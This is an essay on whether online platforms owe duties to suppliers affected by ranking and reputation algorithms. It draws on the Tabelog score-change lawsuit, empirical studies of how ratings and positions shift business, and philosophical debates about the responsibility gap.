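# Are Platforms Responsible for Who Gets Business? Moral and Legal Duties for Ranking and Reputation Algorithms

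## What does it mean for an algorithm to stand in for a market or for social judgement?

A platform is a company whose online service connects customers with suppliers and which decides how the suppliers appear. Suppliers are those who seek business through the service, such as sellers, restaurants, drivers, hosts and freelancers. Most platforms use a ranking algorithm to determine which suppliers a customer sees and in what order. Many also publish a reputation score, a number or grade that the platform computes from reviews, past transactions or other data. People who once looked around or asked a neighbour now often rely on these rankings and scores. Whether platforms owe anything to the suppliers who lose business as a result is a question in moral philosophy and several branches of law, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of duty.

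The Japanese restaurant-review website Tabelog is a simple example of the problem. By its own count, it lists more than 890,000 restaurants and almost 88 million reviews. On 21 May 2019 Kakaku.com, the company that runs the site, changed the formula for its five-point scores. Part of the change lowered the scores of chain restaurants, defined as two or more outlets with the same name and operator, but exempted family restaurants and fast-food outlets. One barbecue chain with 21 restaurants lost 0.2 points on average and sued, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Algorithm Change Violates Japanese Antitrust Law* (2022). The Tokyo High Court rejected the chain's claim on appeal in 2024, but found that Kakaku.com had not notified the affected member restaurants before or after the change. No restaurant had a contractual right to refuse or contest a score.

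A fifth of a point can matter on Tabelog, where only about 3% of restaurants score above 3.5 and about 0.07% above 4, according to *Ratings and Rankings*, the site's guide to its scores. A restaurant that slid overnight from 3.6 to 3.4 would drop out of that top 3% even though its cooks, menu and reviews had not changed. Does anyone owe it an explanation, a correction or money?

### From a review to a sale

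In *Reflections on Algorithmic Reputation*, the information scholar Katell (2020) describes reputation as a three-stage process in which an assessor judges a subject. The assessor notices or acquires information about the subject (collection), turns it into an assessment (synthesis) and passes the assessment on to an audience (production). Katell prefers this account to the more familiar picture of reputation as something a person has, because it shows that the assessor chooses what to notice, what to make of it and whom to tell.

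Katell writes about human subjects and sets firms aside, so the scheme does not fit restaurants exactly. It fits a family noodle shop fairly closely, and a company with 21 outlets and a legal department less well. Still, its stages describe how information is handled, which is much the same whether the subject is a person or a firm.

Collection begins when a customer writes a review after a meal, or when the platform records a click or a booking. Tabelog acknowledges in its guide that a restaurant in a secluded neighbourhood, or one with few seats or short hours, will attract fewer reviews. The operator then decides what to count. Tabelog gives no influence to people in the restaurant trade or to food celebrities, and may leave out reviews of unusual menus. On Yelp, an American review site, only the reviews that the company's software currently recommends count towards a business's average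 (Yelp, 2026). In its report for 2025, Yelp classed 17% of reviews as "not recommended", while staff had removed another 11% and reviewers had withdrawn 2%, so 30% of reviews did not count.

Yelp describes this software as fully automated and says that it uses hundreds of signals, applies the same rules to every business, and can't be overridden by employees. This guards against favouritism but doesn't establish that the signals are good ones. Singhal and Pacheco (2025), in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, found that the software disproportionately classified reviews as "not recommended" when they came from less-established users, those with fewer friends and fewer past reviews. A restaurant whose guests seldom write reviews would therefore have a larger share of its reviews set aside, both praise and complaints, than one popular with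 frequent reviewers.

Synthesis depends on how the ratings are weighted. The High Court found that before the 2019 change, Tabelog calculated a weighted average by multiplying each reviewer's rating by that reviewer's weight, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the weights. An invented restaurant with ratings of 5, 4 and 3 would score 4.0 with equal weights. If the operator decided that the third reviewer was an expert who should count four times as much as each of the others, the score would fall to (5 + 4 + 12) ÷ 6, or 3.5, even though no reviewer had changed their rating.

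Tabelog's real formula has more parts, but it has the same property. The site sets each reviewer's influence separately for each category of food and recalculates scores twice a month. Its guide gives the example of a ramen shop whose score falls because one reviewer's influence in the ramen category has waned, even though the menu and the number of reviews haven't changed. Amazon also uses models instead of a simple average for its product ratings, and these factor in how recent a review is and whether the reviewer bought the product. A help page that an Amazon moderator quoted to sellers adds that a rating without a verified purchase does not count until the customer adds text, a picture or a video. GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings* reported the switch to a machine-learned model in 2015, and the company has worked roughly this way since.

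Production covers what the customer finally sees, and here the operator also decides what to sell. A platform does not have to list suppliers in order of their scores. Tabelog sells restaurants priority in its "Default" sort order but says that payment does not affect their scores. Two restaurants with the same score can therefore have very different exposure, the share of customers' attention that a position brings.

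Advertising can also affect a restaurant's score indirectly, even though payment plays no part in the scoring formula. Japan's competition authority, the Japan Fair Trade Commission, explained how in its opinion on the Tabelog case, which the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu has summarised. Restaurants can pay for more exposure to attract more customers, who leave more reviews. More reviews can raise the score, which attracts more customers again.

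The sale comes after all this, and Katell's scheme does not include it. A customer looks at the page and freely chooses where to eat. That choice comes between the platform's decisions and the supplier's income, and much of the argument about responsibility concerns how much weight to give it.

### What the score replaces

A diner without a review site has to search by walking down a street, reading the menus in the windows, looking at who is eating inside and comparing prices. This takes time, and nobody can check more than a few places. But diners start from different streets and care about different things, so they make different mistakes, and one walks past a good restaurant that another finds. Nobody plans the distributive outcome, which is how much business each restaurant ends up with. When most diners start from the same list, they all repeat its errors.

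Or the diner can ask around. Katell cites the psychologists Cameron Anderson and Aiwa Shirako, who define reputation as the beliefs and evaluations that a community forms about one of its members. A business can have several reputations at once. A bar can be popular with students and have a bad name among their parents, so what a stranger hears depends on whom they ask. One person's view also carries little weight until others share it. A score merges these opinions into a single figure that everyone reads, including people who have nothing in common with the reviewers.

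An algorithm that stands in for a market or for social judgement has a designer, which the thing it replaces lacked. Katell therefore calls algorithmic reputations designed reputations. One company writes the formula and keeps at least part of it private. Tabelog publishes the general factors behind its scores but withholds the full method, saying that disclosure would help people manipulate the scores. These systems also operate on a new scale. Nordot, in a news report on the High Court's ruling, gave Tabelog about 90 million monthly users, and Google Maps received over a billion reviews in 2025, according to Samantaray in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*. Besides speed and scale, Katell points to the appearance of objectivity. A score with two decimal places looks like a measurement, but the High Court described Tabelog's scores as subjective in origin.

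Secrecy and bad luck hurt businesses long before platforms existed. Gossip has no published rules or appeals procedure, and a town can shun a good cook out of prejudice. In a street market, trade goes to whoever has the corner pitch. Platforms differ because a supplier with a grievance can now take it to an identifiable company that could have written the formula differently and can rewrite it at the next update.

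The replacement is also incomplete. Japan Finance Corporation's *女性は飲食店に関する情報の収集・発信に積極的* (2019) reports a survey of how people in Japan looked for restaurants, conducted in March 2019, two months before Tabelog's change. Family, friends and acquaintances came first, and restaurant websites such as Tabelog second. On those sites, 81.7% of respondents attached importance to the price range and about two thirds to the menu and the photographs, so many of them were still doing some searching of their own. An algorithm is a social proxy to the extent that people use its output in place of their own search or a community's judgement. The argument that a platform is accountable because it has replaced a market is therefore stronger where customers see only the score than where they merely glance at it.

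### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who say that a platform is responsible for a supplier's losses may mean any of four things. The weakest is causal responsibility, which means only that the platform's act was one of the causes. In the Tabelog case, the High Court accepted that the change had lowered the chain's scores but still held that Kakaku.com had done nothing unlawful. Reviewers and diners also contributed to the losses, and few people would say that a diner who chose another restaurant had wronged the chain.

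Moral responsibility also requires that the company can rightly be held to answer for the act, and so could be blamed if the act was wrong. This depends partly on what the company could foresee and control. A company is liable when the law requires it to pay damages, pay a fine or change its conduct. Moral responsibility and liability often occur separately. For example, a legislature can impose liability without fault, and a company can behave shabbily without breaking the law.

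Accountability means having to explain oneself to someone who can impose consequences. It does not imply guilt, since a company can explain itself and be cleared. Katell, drawing on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, argues that people held to a standard may demand a justification for it. A help page does not provide this kind of accountability, because a restaurant that finds the explanation unconvincing can do nothing about it. A lawsuit comes closer. Kakaku.com had to defend its reasons before judges, but the public copy of the judgment redacts the details of the formula, so other restaurants cannot assess those reasons themselves.

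### Two complaints and three duties

Suppliers bring two different kinds of complaint against platforms. Before the restaurant chain sued Tabelog, a restaurant in Hokkaido had sued the site to have users' posts about it deleted, a case the legal scholar 小倉 (Ogura) discusses in *「食べログ」事件判決についての雑感*. The Hokkaido restaurant objected to what users had written and faulted Tabelog for keeping the posts online. If such posts are unlawful, a court can order them removed without harming any other restaurant.

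The chain complained that Kakaku.com had sent business elsewhere. Every review on the site might be honest and lawful, leaving nothing to delete. Any wrong lay in how the company calculated its scores. A remedy is also harder to devise, because moving one restaurant up the page moves another down. The High Court made the related point that a ban on score-lowering changes would harm the restaurants that deserved to rise.

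When a business complains of lost custom, it helps to ask which duty the platform is supposed to have broken. A process duty concerns how the ranking is done, and covers disclosure, explanation, notice and appeal. A Japanese statute in force since February 2021, for example, requires disclosure of the main factors behind a ranking to both suppliers and customers (NLI Research Institute, 2022). Katell's account shows the limits of such a duty. To influence a reputation, its subject must know about the assessment, understand the standard and be able to meet it. Disclosure helps with the first two conditions, but it does little for a restaurant marked down for belonging to a chain, because the restaurant can hardly change that.

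A non-discrimination duty forbids a platform from favouring its own products or disadvantaging suppliers on forbidden grounds, such as race. It cannot forbid all unequal treatment, because the purpose of a ranking is to treat suppliers unequally, so each forbidden ground needs its own justification. The barbecue chain maintained that chain membership has nothing to do with taste, price, service or atmosphere, the things on which restaurants fairly compete. Kakaku.com replied that the adjustment brought scores closer to what ordinary diners thought. They disagreed about whether chain membership is relevant to a restaurant's score, and a general rule against discrimination does not settle that question.

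An outcome duty is the most demanding of the three, and the most contested. It would make a platform answer for the distribution of business even when the process was fair. In a town where the formula is public, notice and appeals work well and the platform plays no favourites, ten restaurants might still take nearly all the bookings because their early reviews keep bringing in new reviewers. Only an outcome duty would give the other restaurants a claim. Operators can already choose to act on such patterns, though whether they are ever obliged to is a separate question. According to Tabelog's guide, its formula may take account of factors that make reviews easier or harder to attract, which would help a small restaurant on a back street.

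A platform can keep any one of these duties while breaking another. It may use a secret formula that is even-handed, or announce openly that its own brand always comes first. If it shared out bookings equally by a hidden lottery, it might satisfy the strictest outcome duty while telling its suppliers nothing.

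## How much of a supplier's business depends on its rank and rating?

These duties would matter little if customers chose the same suppliers whatever the platform displayed. To measure the platform's effect, researchers need cases where the display changes while the supplier stays the same. Comparing highly rated suppliers with poorly rated ones isn't enough, because good work attracts both praise and customers. For example, *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) reports that sellers with better reputations in one online market made more sales, whether or not anyone had graded their goods, but those sellers may have had better stock.

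### Half a star on Yelp

Yelp displayed each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half-star, so an average of 3.24 appeared as three stars and 3.26 as three and a half. Customers therefore saw a half-star difference between restaurants that reviewers had rated almost equally. Luca (2011), in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, matched Yelp ratings with revenue records from the Washington State Department of Revenue and looked for jumps in revenue at the rounding thresholds, a method economists call regression discontinuity design. The data covered all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011).

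Luca found that an extra star raised revenue by 5–9%. For a restaurant that takes in $1 million a year, that is $50,000 to $90,000 in extra revenue, not profit. In *Learning from the Crowd* (2012), Anderson and Magruder used the same kind of design to study reservations and found that an extra half-star made restaurants sell out more often.

Luca's effect came entirely from independent restaurants. Ratings made no difference to chain restaurants, presumably because diners already know what a chain serves. This suggests that restaurants like the barbecue chain that sued Tabelog have the least to lose from a lower score, though a company with 21 outlets is much less familiar than a global burger brand, and Tabelog's users may rely on scores more than Seattle's diners did.

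The design compares only restaurants close to a threshold, in one city, in Yelp's early years. It also does not show where the extra money came from. If diners switched from neighbouring restaurants, the rating redistributed business without creating any.

Inaccurate ratings can still increase sales. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026), a theoretical paper on why sellers manipulate ratings, cites research by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio on purchased Amazon reviews. They found that bought reviews raised ratings temporarily and increased sales, and that sellers of low-quality products were the main users. The paper also distinguishes how ratings inform buyers from how platforms use them to award badges and visibility. Buyers who distrust ratings because many sellers have five stars can discount them, but the sellers keep their visibility.

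How high a rating seems depends partly on whether it is shown in stars or numerals. People read partly filled stars as about 0.12 points higher than the true rating and numerals as about 0.05 points lower, according to the American Marketing Association's *Consumers Perceive Star Ratings to Be Higher than Numerals*. A restaurant rated 3.5 would look like a 3.62 in stars and a 3.45 in numerals, a gap of 0.17 points, which is nearly as large as the 0.2 points that the barbecue chain lost.

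### Position on a page of hotels

Rank is harder to study than rating because platforms try to put the best matches first. The travel site Expedia avoided this problem by showing some customers hotels in random order. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches made between November 2012 and June 2013, about a third of them with randomly ordered results. In the randomly ordered searches, the top hotel was on average no better than the bottom one.

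Ursu found that, after allowing for price, star class, review score and other features, a hotel in the first five places was about six percentage points more likely to get a click than one in twenty-first place or below. Once a customer had clicked, however, position made no difference to the chance of a booking. Higher hotels got more bookings because more customers had looked at them.

Under Expedia's usual ranking, by contrast, clicks on higher hotels were also more likely to end in a booking, as one would expect if the algorithm had put well-matched hotels near the top. A researcher with only those searches would have mistaken some of the effect of the hotels' own merits for an effect of position. Ursu valued one place in the list at $2.64 on average, whereas estimates from earlier work without random ordering were as high as $35.

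Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so customers who looked at the page and left are missing. It also included a disproportionate number of searches that ended in a booking. Ursu's comparisons between positions are therefore more reliable than the overall totals.

*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022, revised March 2026) reanalyzes 51,510 of the randomly ordered searches from the same experiment and supports the basic finding. On a typical page of 26 hotels, moving a hotel from the middle to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.82 percentage points, about 40% of the average click rate. Its chance of a booking rose by 0.104 percentage points, about 38% of the average booking rate. The similar proportions fit Ursu's view that position affects bookings by affecting clicks.

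Position matters much more to some hotels than to others. Some gained about twice the average from a better position, and others gained almost nothing. Cheaper hotels gained more than expensive ones, with the effect on bookings about 80% smaller for a hotel at the ninetieth percentile of price than for one at the tenth.

### How a small lead grows

Position can turn a trivial difference in quality into a large difference in business. Suppose that position *k* gets exposure of 1/log₂(1 + *k*), a formula researchers often use to model how attention declines down a list. First place gets 1/log₂2, or 1, and second place gets 1/log₂3, or about 0.63. Relevance is the chance that a customer who looks at an offer will buy, and sellers A and B have relevance of 0.81 and 0.80. If the algorithm correctly puts A first every time, A gets 1 ÷ 1.63 of the exposure, about 61%, and B gets 39%.

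If 1,000 customers each look at one seller in a month, about 613 look at A and 497 of them buy, while about 387 look at B and 310 of them buy. With equal exposure, A would have made 405 sales and B 400. The algorithm correctly ranked A above B, but the unequal exposure widened the gap from five sales to 187.

Now suppose the platform treats past sales as a sign of quality and adds a tenth of each seller's share of last month's sales to its relevance score. A had 62% of sales and scores about 0.872. B had 38% and scores about 0.838. A's lead has grown from 0.01 to more than 0.03, so B would need a much bigger improvement to overtake A.

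A third seller, C, then arrives with relevance of 0.82, the best of the three. C has no sales and starts in last place. After a month C has sold enough to pass B, who drops to third and now has half as much exposure as A. But C never catches A, because first place keeps bringing A enough sales to stay there, even though people who look at C are more likely to buy than people who look at A. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, in which an early lead attracts further success, whatever produced the lead.

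The bonus for past sales in this example is hypothetical, and a platform could shrink it or give newcomers a trial period near the top. The example shows only that an accurate ranking can still divide business very unevenly, and that counting past sales in the ranking can make it inaccurate.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Real markets run only once, so nobody can observe whether a bestseller would have sold as well with different early customers. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same market several times. Their 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

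One group chose songs without knowing what others had chosen, and the researchers used each song's share of this group's downloads as a measure of its quality. They randomly assigned the other participants to one of eight "worlds". These participants could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song could do well in one world and badly in another. Quality still mattered, as the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

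Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, arranged randomly for each participant. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, much as a platform might list them. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second version. That version combined the influence of download counts and position, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

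In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking of songs and showed the false figures to some of their 12,207 participants. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs. But the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole, so a false start did not erase every difference between songs.

These experimental music markets differ from most platforms. Downloading a song is a much smaller commitment than booking a hotel. Downloads are also unlimited, whereas a full restaurant has to turn people away, and some of them will eat next door. On the other hand, Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing and media attention add to it. The experiments show that cumulative advantage can arise when people choose freely from the same options, but they do not measure its size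 on Tabelog or Amazon.

### A freelancer's first rating

New suppliers are at a particular disadvantage because they have no record for customers to judge. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) tested the value of a first job and a public evaluation on oDesk, a freelance marketplace later renamed Upwork. Pallais advertised data-entry jobs of up to ten hours, received 3,767 applications from people asking for $3 an hour or less, and hired 952 of them at random. Everyone who did the work received a performance rating from one to five. Half of those hired were eligible for a detailed public comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least four, while the others could get only a bland comment.

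Among people with no previous oDesk job whom Pallais did not hire, 12% found work on the site in the next two months, and average earnings were about $10. Among newcomers who were hired and eligible only for the bland comment, 30% found further work, and average earnings were about $27. These figures exclude the experimental job.

The timing suggests that the workers got more jobs because of their evaluations. For just over a week, other employers could see that someone had hired these workers but could not yet see their ratings. During the week of the job, the workers were no more likely than the control group to find other work, but they were more likely to do so in the week after the ratings appeared. Search rank probably had little effect, because employers initiated fewer than 9% of the hired workers' later applications. Usually, the worker applied and the employer then read the profile.

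One more ordinary rating had no measurable effect on experienced workers, but a detailed evaluation helped them considerably. Those eligible for one earned $187 on average over two months, compared with $101 for those eligible only for the bland comment. Among workers rated four or five, however, revealing that a worker had missed the deadline cut that worker's earnings by about $35.

Pallais chose at random whom to hire but based the ratings on the quality of the work, so the experiment measures the value of having a public record rather than the value of an extra star. It also does not show whether the newcomers took jobs from others, so Pallais compared oDesk's 74 job categories and found that employment rose and wages fell in the categories that the hiring had affected most. Pallais concluded that the gains had not come entirely at other workers' expense. That comparison was not randomised,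 so it is weaker evidence than the effect on the people hired.

### Places for sale on Amazon

When a platform sells the top of the page, suppliers who have not paid move down. Expedia reserved certain places on the page for advertisements for unnamed hotels at a discount. When one of these advertisements appeared, the next hotel moved down a place, even though its order among the ranked hotels was the same. Using Expedia's data, Ursu found that customers were then less likely to click on that hotel.

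*Sponsored is the New Organic* (Dash, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this displacement occurs on Amazon. The researchers ran 4,800 searches on its American, Indian, German and French sites and collected about 2.4 million unpaid results and 638,000 paid ones. They describe nearly 30% of the results as sponsored, but they calculate their percentages by dividing paid results by unpaid ones. Paid results made up about 21% of all results.

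The top of the page had more advertising than that average suggests. At least one advertisement came before the first unpaid result in about 85% of searches, and usually there were two or three. In ordinary searches of the American site, 46% of these advertisements were for products that did not appear in the first three pages of unpaid results. The advertised products also cost more than the leading unpaid ones in 71–81% of comparisons, depending on the country.

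Customers paid more for the advertised products, but ratings don't consistently show that these products were worse. In one set of searches, the leading advertisements had lower average customer ratings than the top unpaid products in 43.5% of American cases and 59.9% of French ones.

Dash and colleagues found that many products advertised on Amazon already had plenty of exposure, although Amazon presents advertising as a way for products without much exposure to be seen. In ordinary American searches, 48% of the leading advertisements were for products with at least 1,000 ratings, while the median product had 57. Amazon's unpaid ranking draws on past clicks and purchases, so an established seller who buys attention now may also gain a better unpaid position later. In the example of the three sellers, A would be paying to stay ahead of C.

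The audit measured where products appeared but not sales, so it does not show how much income the displaced sellers lost. It also covers only one point in time, no later than 2024.

### Would customers have found the best suppliers anyway?

A platform might reply, with some truth, that its ranking only reflects quality, and that customers would have found the good restaurants and hotels anyway. Clicks on hotels near the top of Expedia's usual ranking were more likely to lead to bookings, the best songs seldom failed in any of the experiment's worlds, and diners who already knew a chain ignored its star rating.

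But the reply cannot explain why customers clicked more often on the higher hotels in the random lists, where the order had nothing to do with the hotels themselves. Greminger's results also weaken the reply. The hotels that customers found most appealing tended to gain the most from a better position, but they should have gained little if customers would have found them anywhere on the page. These hotels therefore also tended to lose the most when an algorithm put them near the bottom.

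Hidden quality also can't explain why a song succeeded in one world and not in another, because the songs were the same and participants were assigned to worlds at random. A good algorithm may well send customers to better suppliers than they would have found by themselves. That would be a reason to defend rankings, but it still means that they affect who gets the business, because an algorithm can improve customers' choices only by changing them.

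The evidence is therefore good enough to conclude that platforms are causally responsible, in the weakest sense, for part of how business is distributed among suppliers, though how large a part depends on the supplier. A better display might bring an independent restaurant several per cent more revenue and a chain nothing, while a single public rating can determine whether a freelancer without a record gets any work. These are averages over many suppliers, and they cannot be used to work out what one particular restaurant would have earned if its score had not changed. That would require reconstructing what would have happened instead, including the choices of thousands of customers who were free to go elsewhere.

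## Who is morally responsible for a result that nobody chose?

A platform can cause a supplier's losses without being morally responsible for them. A food-delivery company might design its ranking algorithm to list first the restaurants each customer is most likely to order from. The algorithm learns from past orders, and one week a curry house drops from third place to fortieth, perhaps because couriers are slow getting up the hill to it and a few customers cancelled. The restaurant loses half its orders. Nobody at the company chose to lower its ranking, and probably nobody there has heard of it.

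### Control and knowledge

Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions for moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains, but most include control and knowledge. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias requires both, holding people responsible only if they know the relevant facts about what they are doing and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

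*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) divides the conditions differently. Under its account, moral responsibility requires role, causal and capacity responsibility, which it illustrates with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks a ship. The captain has role responsibility because looking out for hazards is a captain's job, and causal responsibility because nobody could explain the wreck without mentioning the drinking. The captain also has capacity responsibility, unless the drinking came from something like severe clinical anxiety or the captain lacked access to important information.

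The delivery company has role responsibility because it took on the job of ranking restaurants. It also has causal responsibility, because the curry house's fall can't be explained without mentioning the objective. The company controls the ranking indirectly. Its employees couldn't rank thousands of restaurants by hand for every customer, but the company chose the objective and the data, and it can go back to last week's version. Knowledge is the hardest condition to satisfy. The company knew nothing about the curry house, but it could have worked out that its objective would push down restaurants with slow deliveries.

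The company's ignorance is therefore a much better excuse if the owner is complaining about what happened to the curry house than if the complaint is about what happened to slow restaurants in general. Suppose that 2,000 restaurants have slow deliveries, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of losing half its orders under the new objective. The company should expect about 200 to lose that much. If the chances are independent, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 13, so the number will almost certainly fall between 160 and 240. Real restaurants compete with one another, so their chances aren't independent and the true range would differ. Still, the company can be confident about the total while correctly believing that any given restaurant will probably avoid such a loss.

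### Could the algorithm be to blame?

Most philosophers reject excusing the company by holding the algorithm itself responsible. Rubel and colleagues follow P. F. Strawson, who connected responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and admiration, which people have towards those they share a relationship with. A crew might be impressed by an autopilot that brought the ship through a storm, but they would not admire it as they would a captain. Rubel and colleagues also think that responsible agents must be able to explain their intentions and reasons, and a ranking algorithm has no intentions or reasons to explain.

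It can't respond to reasons either. The American Philosophical Association's blog (2023) points out that a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive. The owner could tell a human manager that roadworks had closed the hill for a fortnight. An algorithm with no input for roadworks would rank the restaurant as before.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) reports that Luciano Floridi, J. W. Sanders and Mark Coeckelbergh disagree, defending accounts of responsibility that are less centred on human beings. It also cites research by Noh, which found that laypeople spread responsibility across networks of humans and machines. But regarding someone as responsible does not make them so, as the philosopher Marina Oshana argues in a passage quoted by Rubel and colleagues. Blaming the algorithm would also do little for the owner, because an algorithm cannot apologise, pay compensation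 or decide to change its objective.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes the rejection further, arguing that a system either can or cannot stop optimising for the sake of a norm, and that one that cannot has no share of responsibility. Its designers, deployers and operators must therefore carry that responsibility, and the paper calls the idea that it disappears into the machine a "mirage".

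That conclusion needs another step, because a machine's lack of responsibility does not show that some person is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole, and it would be unfair to blame the technician or anyone else. Some losses are accidents, and a company could say that the curry house's loss was one of them. To reject that defence, one has to find something that people at the company did or should have done.

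### When everyone did a small part

Finding those people can be difficult. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and identified four barriers to it: many people contribute to a system, developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, reconsiders these barriers for machine learning.

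Nissenbaum called the first barrier the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum used an account of blame in which a person is blameworthy for a harm if their action was faulty and contributed significantly to it. In a large organisation, there may be nobody whose action clearly meets both conditions. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor responses to early reports all contributed.

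At the delivery company, a data scientist might have trained an accurate model. A product manager might have chosen completed orders as the objective because that was the company's target for the year. An engineer might have included delivery times because they helped predict orders, and an executive might have approved a one-page summary. Each of them did their job respectably, but together they produced a ranking that took business away from slow restaurants.

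*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) also defines the problem formally. A group's decision procedure has a responsibility gap when no member is "counterfactually" responsible for a bad result, which roughly means that no member could have prevented it. Suppose three managers must approve the new ranking by majority vote, and all of them vote for it. If any one of them had voted against it, it would still have passed two to one, so none of them could have prevented it alone. If each manager had held a veto, any of them could have stopped the change, and all three would be responsible for letting it through.

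One reply is that the company is responsible even if none of its employees is. Rubel and colleagues take this view of role responsibility, which they say does not reduce to the responsibility of any particular developer. Critics of collective responsibility object that only people have intentions. Rubel and colleagues answer that if a company's responsibility does reduce to that of its members, then the members are responsible. That answer is inadequate here, because the problem of many hands arises when no member seems to have enough responsibility.

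It is better to look at how the company organised the work. Directors know that large teams lose track of side effects, and a company, unlike a crowd, can give a named person the job of looking for them and the power to stop a launch. If the directors appoint nobody, that is their own decision, and it meets the conditions of control and knowledge much more easily than the fall of one restaurant does. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to identify who did what, but someone may still have had a duty to organise the work better.

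### Does learning leave nobody responsible?

Matthias makes the more radical claim that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. The argument begins with ordinary machines, for which the manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave. An operator who uses it according to that specification takes over control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, people who burn down their houses with candles are to blame for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is at fault.

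A learning machine disrupts this arrangement because it keeps changing its rules while in use. It also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, and calls this lack of a responsible person the responsibility gap.

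The curry house seems to be in the same position as the executive, but a platform has more control than a lift manufacturer. It runs the algorithm it builds rather than handing control to a separate operator, and it can inspect its records or restore an earlier version within hours. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers autonomous systems that cause harm and have no identifiable human owner, but suppliers on Yelp or Tabelog can identify who owns the algorithm.

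Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but suggests that there may have been no safer system to sell. That excuse is weaker for a platform, which could sort restaurants by distance, price or average rating. Customers might like the results less, and these rules would also favor some restaurants over others, but the company could predict their effects more easily.

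In another footnote, Matthias accepts that manufacturers can foresee errors statistically, but he finds this of no use in assigning responsibility, because even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, a particular lift may not. This is a fair point about a single failure. But the distribution of business among restaurants is itself a statistical fact, so a company that knows roughly how many restaurants will lose business, and what kind, knows the outcome it would have to answer for. If there is a responsibility gap, it therefore covers the curry house's fall, but the company is still responsible for the overall pattern of losses.

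Philosophers have been arguing about the gap since 2004. *The Accountability Horizon* divides them into "fatalists", who think nothing can close it, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty, with several positions in between. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argued that there are four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active responsibility to prevent harm. On this view, the delivery company might deserve no blame for what happened to the curry house but still owe its owner an explanation, or have a duty to prevent it from happening again.

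Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm they caused, even if they were not at fault, when they already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but would wrong the parents by shrugging and walking away. They may demand that the driver explain what happened and acknowledge having been part of it. When an autonomous lorry kills someone, engineers, testers and interface designers may all be answerable in this way.

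The philosopher David Shoemaker, whom Kiener discusses, would say that the lorry driver is not answerable for the accident, because it does not reflect the driver's judgement. This disagreement matters less for platforms, because a ranking objective reflects the company's judgement about what should count. The company would therefore be answerable for the objective on either account.

A more serious difficulty is that Kiener's argument requires an earlier obligation to guard against the harm. Drivers must take care not to hit children, but businesses have no general duty to protect one another's trade. A baker who opens across the street from another and takes half the customers owes nobody an explanation. Kiener's argument therefore applies to lost business only if the platform already has a duty to its suppliers. That duty might come from a contract, from an assurance that the ranking is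 fair, or from a claim in justice, if suppliers who lose out have one.

Some philosophers think a responsibility gap can be a good thing. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people sometimes face moral choices with no fully satisfactory answer, and that handing these choices to a machine can relieve them of a heavy burden. Someone has to rank fortieth, and letting a rule decide who may be kinder and less open to favouritism. But most rankings involve no tragic choice, and the company earns money from them. Even where an impersonal rule is best, somebody has to choose it and should be able to explain why.

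### Who gave the algorithm its job?

In *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, Martin (2019) bases a company's responsibility on how it designs its algorithm. Martin argues that algorithms are not neutral, because they have moral consequences and can strengthen or weaken people's rights. They also affect who does what in a decision, so a company that develops an algorithm decides how much people can take part. If its design prevents them from taking responsibility, the company is accountable for the ethical implications of the algorithm in use.

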